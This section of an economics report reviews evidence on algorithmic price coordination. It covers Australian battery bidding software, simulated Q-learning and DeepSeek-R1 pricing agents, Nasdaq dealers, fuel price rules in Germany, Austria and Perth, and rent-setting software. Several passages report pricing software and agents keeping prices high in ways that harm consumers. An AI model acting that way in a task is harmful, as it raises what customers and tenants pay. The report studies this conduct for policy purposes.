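The most detailed recent evidence comes from Australia's electricity market, where battery owners commonly let autobidding software set the quantity and price of the energy they offer in each five-minute period. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) identified which company's software each large battery used. Tesla and Fluence supplied the software for two thirds of the battery capacity with a known provider.

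Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids together, especially after a July 2025 reform made more information public about how much energy was in storage. Similar programs can react to the same information in similar ways, so this pattern alone doesn't prove tacit collusion. The reform also helped batteries store energy when it was abundant and sell it when it was scarce.

To find out whether the software protected other clients' profits, Eschenbaum compared actual bids with alternatives:

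1. A battery may hold energy back because it expects a better price later, so Eschenbaum first estimated what the stored energy was worth.
2. A computer then reran the market as if the battery had offered more energy at the current price.
3. Eschenbaum compared the change in the battery's own profit with the change in the profits of rivals' batteries that used the same software.

Suppose selling the extra energy would earn a battery's owner $300 but lower the price, costing rival owners with the same software $500. An owner interested only in its own profit would sell, while software that gave the rivals' profits full weight would hold the energy back. Eschenbaum expresses this weight as a number between 0 and 1, and the estimate for the evening peak was close to 1.

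The effect appeared only when one company's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Above about 70%, there were too few separate owners to test for it. The effect cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million or so a year, assuming all other bids stayed the same. A regulator who looked only at battery ownership would have missed it, because the software protected the profits of separately owned rivals.

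Eschenbaum tested several other explanations. Hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the bids. Forecasting errors are also an unlikely explanation, since the effect was concentrated in bids submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software but similar size and exposure to prices. None of these groupings explained the bids as well as grouping batteries by shared software.

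This is stronger evidence about sellers' conduct than the German study's, because the researcher could see every bid and recalculate the market's outcome. But it doesn't show why the software behaved this way. Its developers may have programmed it to consider all clients together, or the pattern may have emerged as similar programs adapted to one another. Like the disputes over rent-setting software, the result concerns a shared provider, so it doesn't show that independently developed algorithms would learn to collude.

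### How the effects compare with simulations

The table compares these estimates with two simulations from earlier sections. The German price change comes from the 2021 draft, which reports an increase of 4 cents per litre, or about 3% if a litre costs €1.35.

| Setting | Compared with | Price | Margin or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German markets where all stations adopt | markets without adopters | about +3% | margin +30% to almost +40% |
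| Five online retailers | equal speed, in a model | +5% | profit +10% |
| Marketplace where a seller adopts a repricing tool | before adoption | −10% | not reported |
| Marketplace where a seller adopts resets | before the resets | +11% | not reported |
| Two Q-learning agents that both charge 1.78 | competitive benchmark | +21% | margin +66% |
| Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents | competitive benchmark | +22% | not reported |

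The increases in real markets are mostly smaller than those in simulations, but the gap between the German stations and the Q-learning agents depends on whether it is measured by price or by margin. Wholesale costs and taxes make up most of the price of petrol, so a large rise in the margin adds little to what drivers pay. The German increase in margin is about half as large as the simulated one.

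Simulations also measure prices against a known competitive benchmark, whereas most market studies measure them against prices without the software, which may already have been above the competitive level. German authorities introduced real-time price reporting in 2013 partly because they worried about tacit collusion between fuel stations. If margins were already too high before 2017, the total gap from competitive margins is larger than the table shows.

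In simulations, sellers usually all run the same algorithm, and no outside competitor can enter the market. In Germany, only about a fifth of stations adopted pricing software, and many of those had neighbours that didn't. The average effect of 15% is therefore a better guide to what the software did across Germany than the 30% to 40% in markets where every station used it.

### From repricing tools to language models

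The software in these studies is mostly older and simpler than an LLM agent. Marketplace repricers often follow fixed if-then rules, though The Sling notes that some use machine learning. The German software dates from around 2017. Its developers say it learns from past sales and usually runs without human intervention, but they reveal little about how it works. The Australian data are from 2025 and 2026, but they cover specialised programs that calculate bids within limits the battery's owner sets.

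None of these studies measures the effect of language models on real prices. Sellers may already be using them undetected, since pricing technology is hard to identify from outside. Bichler and colleagues report that researchers have proposed pricing systems based on language models for online shops, and that AI companies now offer designs for them. In these designs, an agent has access to a shop's catalogue, inventory and prices, and can prepare price changes for a person to approve. Because a person makes the final decision, the model is an adviser rather than a pricing agent in the sense used here. That person could reject a price that looks collusive, but could also approve it because it is profitable.

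Language models may not have the same effects as older pricing software. They could follow a repricing rule as a simple tool does, but they can also reason about how a rival will respond. In simulations, the result depended strongly on the prompt and on which prices the models saw. Language models could also reach high prices sooner. A shop that repriced every hour would complete the 300 rounds of Fish and colleagues' experiment in less than two weeks. If German margins took a year to rise, regulators there had far more time to notice.

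## Market data on rules imposed from outside

Regulators usually act after firms have settled into a habit, so data from real markets mostly show how new rules affect established behavior. In the best-documented cases, people set the prices. Software might respond differently to the same rules, because a Q-learning agent cannot read press coverage of its conduct or worry about a lawsuit, as people can.

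### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq market makers were human dealers who quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8.

Dealers who use only even eighths cannot offer a spread below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading activity or the other factors they tested, which raised the question of whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

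National newspapers reported this finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in these stocks fell by nearly 50%. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. In the two stocks for which Christie and colleagues examined individual dealers' quotes, virtually all the dealers switched together.

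No new rule had forced the dealers to change. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, later studied 67 stocks in which dealers began to use odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Many of these shifts took a day or less. Such sudden moves between two stable patterns fit a convention better than a change in dealers' costs, which would normally be more gradual.

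Some economists doubted that this was collusion. Brokers often sent orders to a favourite dealer who promised to match the best quote on the market. A dealer who narrowed their spread therefore won few extra customers and earned less from existing ones. Godek argued in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* that this practice, called preference trading, explains the missing quotes. But preference trading continued after 27 May 1994, so it cannot by itself explain why the dealers changed their quotes that day.

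The two explanations may fit together. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) presents a model in which dealers can keep spreads wide by avoiding odd steps. The model relies on a large tick size to protect wide spreads. If undercutting wins few customers, little punishment is needed to sustain this habit.

In January 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to phase in new order-handling rules. Dealers had to display customers' offers to trade when these beat the dealers' quotes, and they could no longer reserve better prices for private trading networks. Barclay, Christie and co-authors reported in 1999 that spreads fell by about 30% under these rules. The rules, which did not mention odd eighths, reduced spreads by letting investors compete directly with dealers.

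Anonymity may also have helped. Before the reform, every quote carried the dealer's name, so other dealers could harass or refuse to trade with anyone who narrowed a spread. The new rules added quotes from electronic networks, where dealers could hide their identity, to the public display. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) predicted that odd price steps would be more common in anonymous quotes, and found that they were. They also saw signs that some dealers still behaved anti-competitively after the reform.

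### Limiting when petrol stations may raise prices

Since 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time.

In theory, this rule could help or hurt drivers. It makes cheap hours easier to predict, so drivers can plan around them. But it also makes undercutting riskier, because a station that cuts its price at 3 p.m. cannot undo the cut until noon the next day, even if its rivals match it within minutes. A station may also set a higher price at noon because it cannot raise it later that day.

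The Austrian evidence is mixed. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and finds no clear effect on average prices. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) estimates that the rule first lowered petrol prices, but that later transparency measures reversed the benefit. In Germany, by contrast, the same paper finds that price reporting lowered prices by two to three cents per litre.

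Germany adopted the noon rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. According to Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, lawmakers passed it and two other changes to competition law in two weeks. The rule made prices change less often. The German government reports in its *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), an answer to questions from members of parliament, that the average station went from 20–22 price changes a day to 6 or 7.

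Germany's recent fuel price policy does not seem to have made petrol cheaper. Jung and colleagues compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change, subtracting taxes and an international wholesale price. The remaining margin on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, or roughly €2.50 to €3 on a 50-litre tank before value-added tax. They found no clear effect on diesel. A second study, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, used a different statistical method and similarly found that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents, with no discernible effect on diesel.

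Jung and colleagues had no control group, because the rule began everywhere in Germany on the same day. Their short study period also included Easter and a volatile oil market. It is also uncertain who received the extra money. According to the government's answer, the gap between station and wholesale prices returned roughly to its late-March level after 8 April, while the gap between wholesale petrol and crude oil stayed higher. Refiners or wholesalers may therefore have gained more than the stations.

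Higher margins do not prove that the stations colluded, either. Jung and colleagues note that predictable prices could make tacit coordination easier, but stations could also have raised prices independently because each wanted a buffer for the rest of the day. Margins rose slightly more at small and independent stations than at large chains. Yet Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that the independent stations called for an end to the rule in August, so any early advantage may not have lasted. Jung and colleagues do not separate stations that used pricing software from those where people set the prices.

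Even this simple rule was hard to enforce at first. DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) describes an analysis of official data in which 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken it. The government put the deviations at under 3% of all price changes in the first month. Well over 90% of the deviations fell within half an hour of noon, which suggests that technical problems caused at least some of them.

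Most participants at a ministry meeting wanted to abolish the rule, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). Meanwhile, the government agreed on 2 December to add a temporary price cap from January to March 2027, which parliament still has to consider. Bukold (2026), in *Kabinettsbeschluss*, explains the formula:

maximum price = (wholesale price + fixed margin) × 1.19

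The last factor adds value-added tax. For the petrol grade E10, the fixed margin is 12.2 cents, so a wholesale price of €1.50 would give a cap of about €1.93. The cap rises and falls with wholesale prices. Bukold expects it to limit the jump at noon on many more days than an earlier draft would have, but expects stations to respond by lowering their prices more slowly afterwards.

### How a disclosure rule helped sellers coordinate

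Western Australia's Fuelwatch programme, which began in January 2001, was meant to help drivers, but it gave fuel sellers in Perth the information they needed to coordinate. Every station must submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m., and the government publishes them online from 2:30 p.m. The prices take effect at 6 a.m. and stay fixed for 24 hours.

Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 15 years of these prices, which the oil companies, supermarket chains and independent retailers set. Prices moved in cycles. They jumped by about 11 cents a litre on one day, then fell a little each day until the next jump. BP, the largest retailer with 22% of stations, gradually taught its rivals when to jump:

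1. In April 2009, BP started to raise its prices every Wednesday. Its rivals followed on Thursday.
2. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Friday, and the other rivals did too. BP kept to Wednesday for four months, although its stations were 10% to 15% more expensive than its rivals' for two days each week. It then switched to Friday, and the cycle became unstable.
3. In March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase once and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. A week later, its main rivals also settled on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday with some of its stations.
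4. BP occasionally skipped Wednesday again to test whether the others would raise their prices without a leader. Woolworths and Coles failed to do so the first time, but later joined in.
5. In August 2012, BP stopped leading altogether. From then on, the companies raised their prices together on Thursday.

The companies also settled on a common daily price cut of exactly 2 cents. By January 2012, about nine in ten BP, Woolworths and Coles stations and two thirds of Caltex stations were making this cut between price jumps. A larger cut would have stood out immediately in the published data.

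These two habits made it easy to raise margins. If a station starts the week with a margin of 16 cents and cuts it by 2 cents a day, its average over seven days is 10 cents. Starting 1 cent higher raises the week's average by 1 cent. The actual average was 4.85 cents before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also rose in other Australian cities, so only part of this increase was specific to Perth. Byrne and de Roos estimate that part at 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64% of the earlier margin, depending on the period and method.

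Fuelwatch made this coordination easier because a retailer could see within a day whether its rivals had followed, and nobody could secretly undercut the others in between. Perth's retailers had to set their prices simultaneously, which was half of the remedy Klein suggested, but they could still see every past price. BP acted much like a committed agent in a population of learners, keeping to a costly pattern until the others adopted one that suited them all.

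The rule did not make collusion inevitable. It had been in force for eight years before BP began its Wednesday increases, and German drivers seem to have benefited from price reporting. Whether disclosure helps customers may depend on how much they use the data compared with retailers. Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10% to 15% of Perth's fuel shoppers used the website each day, whereas every retailer had a reason to watch it. Austria publishes only the cheaper half of stations' prices, which gives stations a reason to compete for a place on the list.

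Private data services can have the same effect as a public website. In Melbourne, petrol retailers shared prices through a commercial platform. Byrne said in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* that the retailers achieved results similar to those of earlier cartels without speaking to each other. A cartel in Quebec had needed up to 65 phone calls in a day to coordinate one price increase. Using a theoretical model of such a platform, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* that removing only one participant may not stop the coordination.

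### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a US software company, provided landlords with programs that recommended a rent for each apartment, usually every day. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data on their actual rents and leases, and that the software used this pooled data in its recommendations. Landlords' staff could reject a recommendation, but the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage made accepting one easier, partly through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically.

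Economists disagree about how much this cost tenants. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software added an average of $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion for all affected tenants in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged independently, which is hard to estimate because the software can also help landlords respond to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim found that its users lowered rents in downturns and raised them in recoveries.

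The settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 restricts the data and design of the software but does not cap rents. Its main terms are:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
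- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' rents.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

This breaks the direct link between competing landlords' current leases, but a landlord's program can still react to rents that rivals advertise publicly. The Perth case suggests that public prices can be enough for coordination. However, petrol retailers there saw complete and exact prices, while advertised rents may leave out discounts and differences between apartments.

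### What current law reaches

Most rules for pricing algorithms deal with agreements or shared software. The table shows how these rules treat two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

| Rule | Conduct it reaches | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, section 1 | agreements that restrain trade | outside |
| California's AB 325 | shared pricing algorithms used in an agreement or combined with coercion | outside |
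| New York's rent law | software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents or lease terms | outside if each agent uses only its own landlord's data |
| European Union, Article 101 | agreements and concerted practices | outside |
| Germany's competition law, section 32f | serious and lasting distortions of competition | possibly inside |

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the prices it recommends. Two shops that bought the same repricing tool would therefore not break this law merely because their prices rose together. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's competition law,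 because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove an agreement at trial if the claim depends on one.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. It applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can break the law without ever speaking to a competitor. The definition does not exempt public data, so it could also cover a landlord's own agent that gathers rivals' advertised rents.

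Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1975 that firms may still adapt to what their competitors do or are likely to do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm. This applies when there is an agreement or concerted practice, but it does not make independent learning a form of either.

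In Germany, if a sector inquiry finds a serious and lasting distortion of competition, the Federal Cartel Office can impose remedies without proving that any firm broke the law. Rengier and Preetz list possible remedies ranging from data access to breaking up companies. In principle, the office could use this power against high prices that algorithms had reached independently. It has begun a case on fuel wholesaling that also examines the role of price information services, but court decisions had put that case on hold by May 2026.
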